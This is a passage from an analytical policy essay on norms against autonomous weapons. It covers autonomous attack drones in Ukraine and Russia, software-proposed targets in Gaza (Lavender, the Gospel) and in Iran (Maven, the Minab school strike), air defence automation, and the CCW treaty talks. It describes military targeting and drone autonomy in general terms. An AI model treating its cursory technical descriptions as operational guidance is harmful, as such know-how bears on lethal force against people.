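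The norm therefore seems to be shrinking in one region, among the members with the most reason to want mines. These are what Finnemore and Sikkink call critical states, and what they do next will be better evidence of whether the norm survives than their withdrawals are. If they keep their mines in depots until they are attacked, and fence and map any minefields they lay, some of the norm will have survived even though the legal rule no longer binds them. Global Rift reports that they are planning to lay mines again.

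The exit clause may have encouraged them to leave when they did. A country that fears invasion knows it cannot withdraw once the fighting starts, so it has a reason to leave while still at peace. Negotiators of a treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same problem. If they let belligerents leave, the rule could disappear when it is most needed, but if they forbid withdrawal during war, the states that most expect a war may leave early or never join.

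## Ukraine: drones that finish the attack without an operator

In Ukraine, software often steers a drone through the last seconds of an attack after a pilot has picked the target. Drones that pick their own targets are much rarer, and the evidence for them is thin, resting mainly on two accounts published in 2026. In one, a Ukrainian drone maker described a test with ten drones two years earlier. In the other, Ukrainian investigators described a Russian attack in July that killed three people. Ukraine's defence ministry says a human still decides whether to strike. The software is improving while the fighting continues, so this war may show whether armies keep a person in charge on principle or only until software makes fewer mistakes than a person.

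### Steering towards a target and choosing one

A typical small attack drone carries a camera, and its pilot steers by the video. The radio link often fails just before the drone arrives, because hills and buildings block the signal to a low-flying drone and nearby enemy jammers drown it out. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle in the video, and software then tracks it and steers the drone towards it even if the link is dead. According to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, Russian forces began using machine vision in mid to late 2023 with the Lancet-3 attack drone. The institute judged in 2025 that such drones could not tell targets apart by themselves.

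Terminal guidance automates only the strike. A drone that chooses its own target also finds and identifies it. Engineers train the drone to recognize certain objects, such as trucks or fuel tanks, and its crew sends it to an area. When the drone recognizes one of these objects through its camera, it dives onto the target without any person having seen it. The Israeli Harpy has long done this with radar signals, but a truck or a soldier seen through a cheap camera is much harder to recognize.

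Both kinds of attack can use the same equipment. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS and a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, told Nover that one chip could recognize targets while another flew the drone (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). Such a drone could already carry out a whole attack by itself, but Ukrainian units did not allow this. A commander who changed that policy might have to remove only the pilot's confirmation.

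### What pushes both armies towards autonomy

Jamming is the main pressure to let drones finish attacks without an operator. If it begins only near the target, terminal guidance is enough, because the pilot has already seen what the drone will hit. If it covers the whole area, the pilot never gets a usable picture, so the drone must choose a target itself or be wasted. The Associated Press (2026) reports that developers now build many systems to rely more on their own software when jammed.

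Both armies also counter jamming with drones that unreel a thin optical cable behind them. Nobody can jam the cable, and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

Ukraine is also short of soldiers to hold a front of about 1,200 kilometres, and Russia's losses are rising relative to its recruitment, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Drones are more plentiful. An American defence official quoted in NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* (2026) estimates that Ukraine will make six to seven million small attack drones in 2026. A pilot can fly only one at a time, but one person could launch many drones that need no pilot.

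RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* reports that Russia has formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt drone crews. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said the goal was for operators to fly drones from any city in the country, with autonomy to follow later. Flying from a distance protects the crew and keeps a person in control as long as the link works. Unless jamming makes remote flying unreliable, then, the danger to crews is not an argument for letting the machine choose.

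Errors and cost hold both armies back. Bondar said in March 2025 that every branch of the Ukrainian forces distrusted the technology because it produced far too many false identifications. In one case, software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the soldiers who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. A better computer might help, but putting an expensive one on a drone that flies only once makes little sense. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reported that hardware limits kept full autonomy "well out of reach".

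### How much the armies have delegated

Pilots still flew most drones in June 2026, when the two armies were launching thousands a day at each other, according to Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). But successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, according to *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, which also says that Ukrainian units use more than 70 different AI systems to strike targets. The ministry gave no starting figure, so these strikes could still be a small fraction of the total.

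The same announcement describes a trial of guidance systems from seven companies, which the ministry ran with Brave1, a government body that supports military technology. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if it succeeded in two of three attempts, and six of the seven did. These drones detected the vehicle themselves, which goes beyond following a pilot's mark. On a real mission, a person chooses the target only if the pilot sees and confirms the drone's detection before the attack.

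Outside observers can easily blur this distinction. The OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an entry in a database of harm caused by AI, describes the drones as autonomous weapons that acquire and engage targets, but the ministry says a person decides on each strike. If counts of "autonomous" attacks include terminal guidance, they will make it look far more common for machines to choose targets than the evidence supports.

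Autonomy is well advanced in drones that attack other drones. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes an interceptor that automates 95 percent of the work of shooting down a Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone, after an operator has selected it. A Shahed carries no people, so destroying one raises few of the usual objections to letting machines kill. But engineers can reuse much of what they learn from building interceptors in weapons aimed at soldiers.

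Russia may already have a drone that selects its own targets. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the V2U, an attack drone seen flying under heavy jamming, selecting targets independently and coordinating with others in its group by visual markings. Bondar inferred these abilities partly from how the drones behaved in battle, which cannot fully show what the software decided. Still, the assessment is a notable change from a year earlier, when Bondar said full autonomy was far from the front line.

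### The ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In an interview published by New Scientist in June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, said that ten small quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut in 2024 in "Terminator mode", with no video feed and no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded from what they found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

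Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only public evidence that this happened, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* reports that no footage shows the drones hitting anyone. Dead soldiers and a wrecked truck do not by themselves show which weapon was used, because artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers around Bakhmut in 2024.

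Accounts also differ over whose drones they were. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* calls them Kokhanovskyy's own aircraft and says the company has not repeated the trial. But PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports that his present company, Aero Center, did not take part, and that he had first-hand knowledge of the project. Some details became more definite as the story spread. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) changes "a couple of soldiers" to two and says the manufacturer "confirmed" the killings, though nobody else had confirmed them.

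Kokhanovskyy's commercial interest is a reason for caution about the claim. He wants Ukraine to change its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that would need a person only at the last step. The claim is still technically plausible, because Bondar described drones with all the necessary parts less than a year after the test.

Ten drones apparently hit only about three targets, and everyone describes the test as a one-off. An academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better militarily. One trial cannot establish that, but a poor result would be enough to explain why nobody repeated the test, even if nobody had a moral objection to it.

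Even if the account is accurate, these may not have been the first such deaths. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's Tripoli government had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones the year before against retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that the drones' programming let them attack without a link to an operator. It did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed a person in that mode, and the manufacturer said that an operator picks the targets. Kokhanovskyy, who claims to know the operation he describes, is more specific and says the drones attacked by themselves and killed people.

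### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city close to the front, and killed a student and two men. In August The New York Times reported that Ukrainian experts and officials believed the drone had chosen its final target itself. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out their evidence. The drone was one of about six Molniyas, cheap Russian attack drones, that were flying together without transmitting radio signals. The wreckage investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. It also contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. One module was unencrypted, and on it the experts found terrain images that helped the drone navigate and code that they said showed which objects it would attack.

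Nvidia corroborated some of this evidence by recognizing its modules in the newspaper's photographs, though it denied selling them in Russia, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The reporters photographed the modules in the wreckage of two drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Ukrainian experts interpreted the code, and their country has an interest in showing that Russian weapons are reckless.

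The missing antennas suggest that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but a drone without an operator can follow stored images to a fixed point and explode there without choosing a target. The claim that this drone chose its target therefore depends mainly on the code.

How much the machine chose is also debatable. Meduza's headline calls the drone fully autonomous, but The Insider reports that operators directed it to a particular gas station, where it was to find a target by itself, apparently a propane tank. This is a borderline case under the distinction that the chair of the Geneva group drew in September, because people had already decided to attack a gas station in a city and left the software to choose the object within it. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, so the three may have died because it flew badly, whatever target it had chosen. A pilot might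 have steered around the building and hit the propane, which could have killed more people.

Analysts disagree about what was new. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Bondar told The New York Times only that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Bondar's wording is safer, because if drones such as the V2U had already killed soldiers at the front, outsiders would probably not know.

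Investigators learned this much partly because some drones failed to explode and the module was unencrypted. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so Russian engineers have had time to fix both problems. Small Wars Journal points out that a weapon without a data link may also leave no operator's log or video. A future rule would need other evidence, such as records that the weapon keeps and the attacker agrees to share.

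### Ukraine's rule on the final stage

Ukraine says publicly that a person makes the final decision, but published accounts of the rule differ. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Taken literally, that would outlaw the terminal guidance the defence ministry is buying. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans. According to UNITED24 Media, a news site linked to the Ukrainian government, the ministry's rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. These two statements can both be true if the ministry gives its units instructions that are neither law nor published policy.

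It is also unclear when the rule began. Bondar said in March 2025 that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI, only a non-binding white paper that aimed not to restrict it. The armed forces' January 2024 doctrine, cited in Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), defines unmanned systems broadly enough to include those that carry out tasks autonomously. The 2024 test therefore may not have broken any rule that existed at the time.

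At the Ukrainian embassy press event where Kokhanovskyy gave the interview, officials indicated that the government was discussing with defence companies how to loosen the rule. Cyber Daily reported that in April Kyrylo Budanov, a former head of military intelligence, called for systems that can identify targets independently and said Ukraine already had some. On 31 July Fedorov, who had recently been defence minister, told The New York Times that the next stage would be weapons that can attack targets independently.

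Fedorov also said that Ukrainian forces were testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Meduza. No deaths from those tests had been reported by late August. Ukraine therefore seems to be testing a practice that its ministry forbids, unless the rule exempts tests or covers only attacks on people. Tom's Hardware's wording of the rule would allow the second reading.

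Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, is more careful. He denies that Ukraine is developing fully autonomous weapons and says people still make the final decision, according to Euromaidan Press. But he told Reuters in June that AI systems could eventually become faster than people, and that human involvement would then slow decisions down.

### Principle or caution

An army that holds a weapon back because the weapon makes mistakes is not obeying a norm. According to Bondar, Ukraine kept people in the loop mainly because the drones made mistakes, and the army treated human confirmation more as a safety measure than an ethical one. Tsvok similarly told the Associated Press that Ukraine's aim was efficiency in battle and not "100% autonomy". That reason for human confirmation would disappear if drones became more efficient without it.

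Some official behaviour suggests that Ukraine expects disapproval. The ministry presents human decisions as an ethical principle rather than a technical precaution, and Ukraine has supported United Nations resolutions on the human role in using force. Ukraine also depends on Western weapons and money, and Britain's defence ministry helps pay for Tsvok's centre. Tannenwald would call this concern about disapproval an instrumental effect of a norm.

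The secrecy around the 2024 test is weak evidence of a norm, because armies also hide new weapons that nobody objects to. Ukrainians guarded the secret less closely than governments usually guard evidence of a crime. A manufacturer disclosed the test at an embassy event, and a former defence minister discussed the Crimea tests with an American newspaper. Syria's government, by contrast, denied every gas attack and never described sarin as the next stage of warfare. The unencrypted module in Zaporizhzhia suggests that Russia did not try hard to hide what its software did either, though it may simply have been careless.

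Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can. That is too sweeping, since Germany was defeated in 1945 without using its nerve agents in battle. But Germany feared retaliation in kind. That fear is a much weaker restraint in Ukraine because both armies are already experimenting with drones that choose targets.

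The Ukrainian rule is closest to what Bode and Huelss call a procedural norm. A person confirms the target because soldiers consider this the proper way to work with software that still confuses one side's troops with the other's. The Crimea tests and the talks about loosening the rule suggest that Ukraine would probably drop it once the software became reliable, though more slowly if its Western backers objected.

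## Gaza and Iran: people who approve targets chosen by software

Armies used software in Gaza from October 2023, and in Iran from February 2026, to find targets much faster than their staffs could by hand. The software only proposed targets, unlike a drone that chooses its own, and a person reportedly approved each strike. But Israeli intelligence officers have described approvals that took about twenty seconds. In Iran, an American missile hit a primary school after officers relied on data that were years out of date.

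### What Lavender and the Gospel reportedly did

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, mainly proposes buildings and equipment to attack. Brumfiel (2023) reports in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* that it passes recommendations to an analyst, who decides whether to send them on to the forces. Tal Mimran, a lecturer who had worked for the Israeli government on targeting, told Brumfiel that 20 officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. Mimran thought the Gospel and related programs could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days.

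Israel had used the Gospel in a short war in Gaza in 2021. A review afterwards found that the software had been trained without examples of what to leave alone, because the army had kept plenty of data on targets but none on the candidates its analysts had rejected. Israel struck about 1,500 targets in that war. It struck more than 22,000 between 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked, and mid-December. Nobody outside the army knows how many of these came from the Gospel.

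Lavender is a program that marks people. Six Israeli intelligence officers described it to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, whose investigation is reprinted in Transcend Media Service's *'Lavender'* (2024). Engineers gave the program data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they matched those characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of such characteristics, including changing phones often and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

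The army set the threshold score above which a person became a potential target. The list held 37,000 people at its peak, but its length depended on the threshold, which officers lowered on days when they ran short of targets.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found that 90 percent were linked to Hamas. According to the officers, the army then let them adopt the program's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. B., a senior officer, described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". B. handled dozens of targets a day and spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man.

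The groups' armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake, which the check could catch. It could not catch a mistake about a man. B. said that most errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that person at home with his family.

If 10 percent of the full list was wrong, the army had marked 3,700 people in error. The number could be higher, because lowering the threshold would normally let in more mistakes. "Accurate" was also loosely defined. An officer who had worked with Lavender's developers said that their training data included civil defence workers, so the program would have learned to treat such workers as militants.

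People also made decisions that would have increased the death toll even if the software's list had been perfectly accurate. Commanders chose to attack low-ranking militants in their homes, and a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a target came home. Two of the officers said the army had permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant.

### The Israeli military's denial

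The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a June 2024 statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that both tools only help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "not a system, but simply a database" and denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

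Much of the disagreement may arise because the statement mostly sets out what the army's procedures require, whereas the officers described what they did under pressure. But the IDF also told the Guardian that it uses no AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That claim is harder to accept, because in a 2023 lecture the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a program that looked for people resembling known militants and ranked them, and said that the army had used it in 2021. The same officer stressed that people made the final decisions.

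The officers' account has weaknesses too. They are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify what they said. A writer for the London Review of Books later interviewed other intelligence veterans, who confirmed that the army used Lavender, Where's Daddy? and the Gospel. One, a reservist, recalled that commanders wanted to show success, "so they lowered their standards". Their accounts support the general picture, but the article takes the figure of twenty seconds from earlier reports and does not independently confirm it.

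### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American staff planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built under a Pentagon contract worth about $1.3 billion. The system grew out of Project Maven and now combines intelligence from many sources, recommends targets and helps staff match weapons to them. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, planners click, drag and drop to do work that used to take hours or days. Maven also contained Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

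*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. By July, the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, although Iran was still fighting.

On the first day, a Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Egypt Independent. President Trump suggested that Iran might be to blame, but The New York Times (2026) reported that within two weeks a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian base. Officers had set the coordinates using old data from the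 Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service.

Reports since then give different explanations for why nobody caught the error. Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school had its own website, but reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt the label. According to The Decoder's summary, the Los Angeles Times found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but other staff missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's computer systems did not share data.

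CNN's sources put more weight on a deliberate choice. They said officials ignored repeated warnings in the target-development platform to recheck the old intelligence, for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian Schoolchildren* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review found three contributing factors: outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The article's headline is much stronger than the findings it reports.

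These explanations can all be true. An old database entry can survive because one note went astray, officials dismissed the alerts and too few people were left to insist on a check. It is still unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed a target that officers had already entered. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked this in March, according to Air Force Times. Investigators gave their findings to the American command for the region in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late November.

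Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. Amodei had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, saying AI like Claude was "simply not reliable enough" for that use, according to Vision of Humanity. But that condition does not cover software that selects targets for a person to approve. A supplier will also struggle to enforce any condition if it cannot find out how the army used its product.

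### How much time a reviewer has

The time available for each decision is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of targets. Neither army has said how many reviewers it had, so any figure depends on assumptions. Suppose there are 20, as in Mimran's example, each working 12 hours a day on nothing else, and that each target is reviewed by one person on the day of the strike. The reviewers then have 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes, a day.

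The first day in Iran had 1,000 targets, which allows about 14 minutes for each. The average over the first month was about 430 a day, or 33 minutes each. In Gaza, the army said in late 2023 that it was striking up to 250 targets a day, or 58 minutes each at that rate. These times would be five times as long with 100 reviewers instead of 20, and half as long if two people had to check every target separately. Under Mimran's older method, one officer took the equivalent of 60 to 120 days to find and check each target.

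The weakest assumption for Iran is that officers review targets on the day of the strike. Planners had presumably prepared much of the first day's list in advance, and the data on Minab were years old. Officers may therefore have had far more than 14 minutes to check the school and not used the time.

The calculation also casts doubt on the idea that lack of time alone explains the twenty-second reviews in Gaza. Sixty such reviews take 20 minutes, so an officer who did "dozens" a day spent only a small part of a shift on them. Another officer explained that a junior militant was not worth an investigator's time. By that account, the reviews were short because the army had decided how much checking a human life deserved. Still, the army could not have combined careful review with such a long list, because spending an hour on each of 37,000 people would have taken the same 20 officers about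 five months.

### How air defence crews became supervisors

Human approval of targets had become brief in air defence long before anyone built Lavender. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined air defence systems in a 2021 study because they are among the oldest weapons with automated targeting, and Bode (2025) summarizes the results in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*. In the 1960s navies feared that low-flying missiles would reach their ships before a crew could react, so engineers automated more and more of the work. By the late 1970s guns such as the Phalanx could track and engage targets automatically. Today 89 states operate various types of air defence systems.

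The operators stayed, but their work changed from controlling the weapon to watching it. For long periods they have nothing useful to do, and then they may have a couple of seconds to authorize or stop an attack. The software is also too complex for most of them to follow, so they can easily misread what it is doing. Bode and Watts connect these problems to the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two cases in which air defences hit friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

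Bode (2026) calls the result nominal human control, in which people appear to perform an important legal or ethical function but lack the time, information or mental capacity to perform it. Each new model reduced the operator's role a little, through the normalization that Bode and Huelss describe, without any government announcing that two seconds of supervision were enough.

Five failures cannot show how often operators prevented a wrongful attack, because prevented attacks rarely become public. The failures also did not all have the same cause. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The navy's inquiry found that the ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

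Air defence crews have to decide quickly because an incoming missile may kill them if they take five minutes to think. Officers in Gaza and Iran mostly lacked that excuse for haste. A militant asleep at home or a building on a naval base seldom has to be struck within minutes. Commanders set the pace themselves, and they could have slowed it at little risk to their own forces.

### The case for the software

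Defenders of these tools argue that people working without them make worse mistakes. The IDF says its systems give analysts the latest intelligence and reduce errors. B., whose account did much to discredit Lavender, partly agreed, trusting a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Fatigue and the desire for revenge do not affect software, and it can search more records than any staff could read.

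The Minab strike gives this argument some support. If CNN's sources are right, the platform flagged the intelligence as old, and people overrode the warning. If the Los Angeles Times is right, better-connected software would have shown the analyst's note to the officers who needed it. A program could also hold back any target whose data were older than a set limit until somebody had looked at a new image. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them".

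Software can also keep records that paper procedures never did, such as which evidence a reviewer opened, how long they viewed it, and what the program recommended. Investigators could then tell whether the reviewer considered the evidence before approving a target.

However, neither army has published error rates with and without its software, so the claim of greater precision has not been publicly tested. Greater precision also would not guarantee fewer wrong targets. If software halves the error rate but lets an army attack fifty times as many targets, the number of errors rises twenty-five-fold. The officers in Gaza said their superiors shouted at them for more targets. The army could instead have used the time the software saved to check each name more carefully.

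Reviewers may also become less able to correct the software as it improves. People who see it get most answers right tend to stop looking for mistakes, a habit known as automation bias. B. said that people checked carefully at first but stopped doing so once Lavender seemed reliable.

### Would a rule on human approval have changed these events?

A rule that required only human approval would have changed very little. By the officers' own account, a person approved each of Lavender's targets, and American officers prepared the coordinates for Minab. The definition under discussion in Geneva would not cover either case, because people intervened in both.

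The norm has some force, since the IDF insists at length that analysts and commanders decide. But a government can satisfy the norm by pointing to its procedures, much as the American air force did with precision bombing in Goddard and Larkin's account.

A stricter rule could require that, before approving a target, reviewers see the underlying evidence, have a minimum time to review it, and be free to reject the target without punishment. Such a rule would have prohibited the 20-second check used in Gaza, and the army would have had to shorten the target list, add reviewers or break the rule. Bode proposes that reviewers be able to compare the software's output with other sources and challenge it, and that armies document how they use the software.

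Such a rule would probably have made less difference in Minab, where a duty to check already existed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. The officials who reportedly ignored warnings on their screens might have ignored another rule, unless they expected somebody to examine their decision afterwards.

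That examination depends on who can see the records. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the American military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings in July and that the Pentagon still withheld them. The public would have learned nothing from even a complete log of approvals as long as only the attacker could read it.

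## Writing a rule while the wars go on: Geneva, Washington and the AI companies

Russia, the United States and Israel all fought wars in 2026, and in October they voted against opening negotiations on autonomous weapons. Three weeks later in Geneva, the 128 members of the CCW agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons by 2028, without deciding whether it will be binding. Governments have a working definition and a timetable but no rule. In the United States, the existing limits are a Pentagon directive and the terms on which companies sell their software. In February the Pentagon blacklisted a company over its terms.

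### Thirteen years of talks

In November 2013 CCW members accepted a French proposal to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings for three years and then set up a formal group of experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven principles, one of which is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon.

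Agreement on anything firmer took much longer. At the review conference of December 2021, many governments wanted a treaty, while the United States favoured a non-binding code of conduct. The members agreed to tell the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the decision reproduced in GGE on LAWS (2022). In 2023 they asked for something more specific, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

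The Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch chaired this last stage and built it around a draft that he kept revising. The group met formally for 30 days in three years. In those years, both armies in Ukraine apparently began trying out drones that choose their own targets. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and In den Bosch said as early as March that governments would miss that deadline, ThePrint reported.

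### What the September report contains

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, so Russia and the United States accepted it too. Its definition covers any system that can choose and attack a target without an operator's intervention, whatever its designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said the group had considered making the definition depend on a system's purpose or main function but had not done so. The definition therefore avoids the "sole object" loophole of the 1899 gas declaration.

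The definition also became looser about which components count as part of a weapon. The chair's draft of December 2025 described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components, while the adopted version requires only a combination "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari illustrates the difference with a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon under the old wording. Under the new wording, a sensor or a data-processing program might count because it can feed data to a network that finds and attacks targets. Governments might have to review the legality of equipment not usually thought of as a weapon. In den Bosch maintained that the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubts this.

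The duties attached to the definition weakened as it broadened. The main ones appear in the summary In den Bosch gave to the review conference's preparatory committee. The law of war, including its prohibitions, applies to these weapons. People must exercise control and judgment so that attacks comply with the law. Armed forces must be able to understand how a weapon will behave and what effects to expect, and they should reduce risks at every stage from design to use. Other provisions cover responsibility and accountability.

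The law of war already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause needless suffering. The report adds no separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has sought such a ban for years and called for it again in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026).

Much of the weakening came in the last week. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs and made fundamental changes at the last minute. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, names the United States and Russia as the countries that pushed to dilute the text. The South Korean weekly 한겨레21 reports in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that phrases on human control and protection disappeared. The March draft called for "context appropriate human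 judgment and control", but the final report has only "control and human judgment". Losing "context appropriate" may not matter much, because the phrase would have let armies argue that a given battle called for very little control.

The purpose of the control matters more. The report requires people to exercise control as a means of making attacks comply with the law. If software one day distinguished soldiers from civilians better than people do, a government could argue that it needed hardly any human control to comply. Campaigners who think it wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill did not get that principle into the report.

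Turkey's delegate narrowed the duties further by saying that "must", throughout the report, refers only to obligations each state already has. The experts also recommended that governments endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, and the Red Cross had urged governments to protect the definition in particular (ICRC (2026)).

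### The October vote and the rival plans

On 29 October, 163 countries voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine countries abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

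The committee had passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in each of the previous three years. The votes were 164 to 5 in 2023, according to *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), then 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. In 2023 the sponsors wanted a report collecting governments' views. In 2024 they obtained talks in New York open to every state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, and in 2025 they pressed the CCW to finish its elements. Support held steady while the demands grew, which is better evidence of a spreading norm than any single vote count.

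But voting for "an instrument" commits a government to very little, since an instrument can be voluntary. Fewer countries are counted as supporters when the question is more specific. The campaign Stop Killer Robots lists 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty, and at the November conference it counted 98 that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

Governments went to Geneva with different plans for the next stage. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and wanted a draft protocol (the CCW's term for a binding treaty on a particular weapon) ready that year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. The United States wanted five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards,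 2026). Russia wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately held it up with a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the following days. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his sequence of events fits the Associated Press report and the adopted wording.

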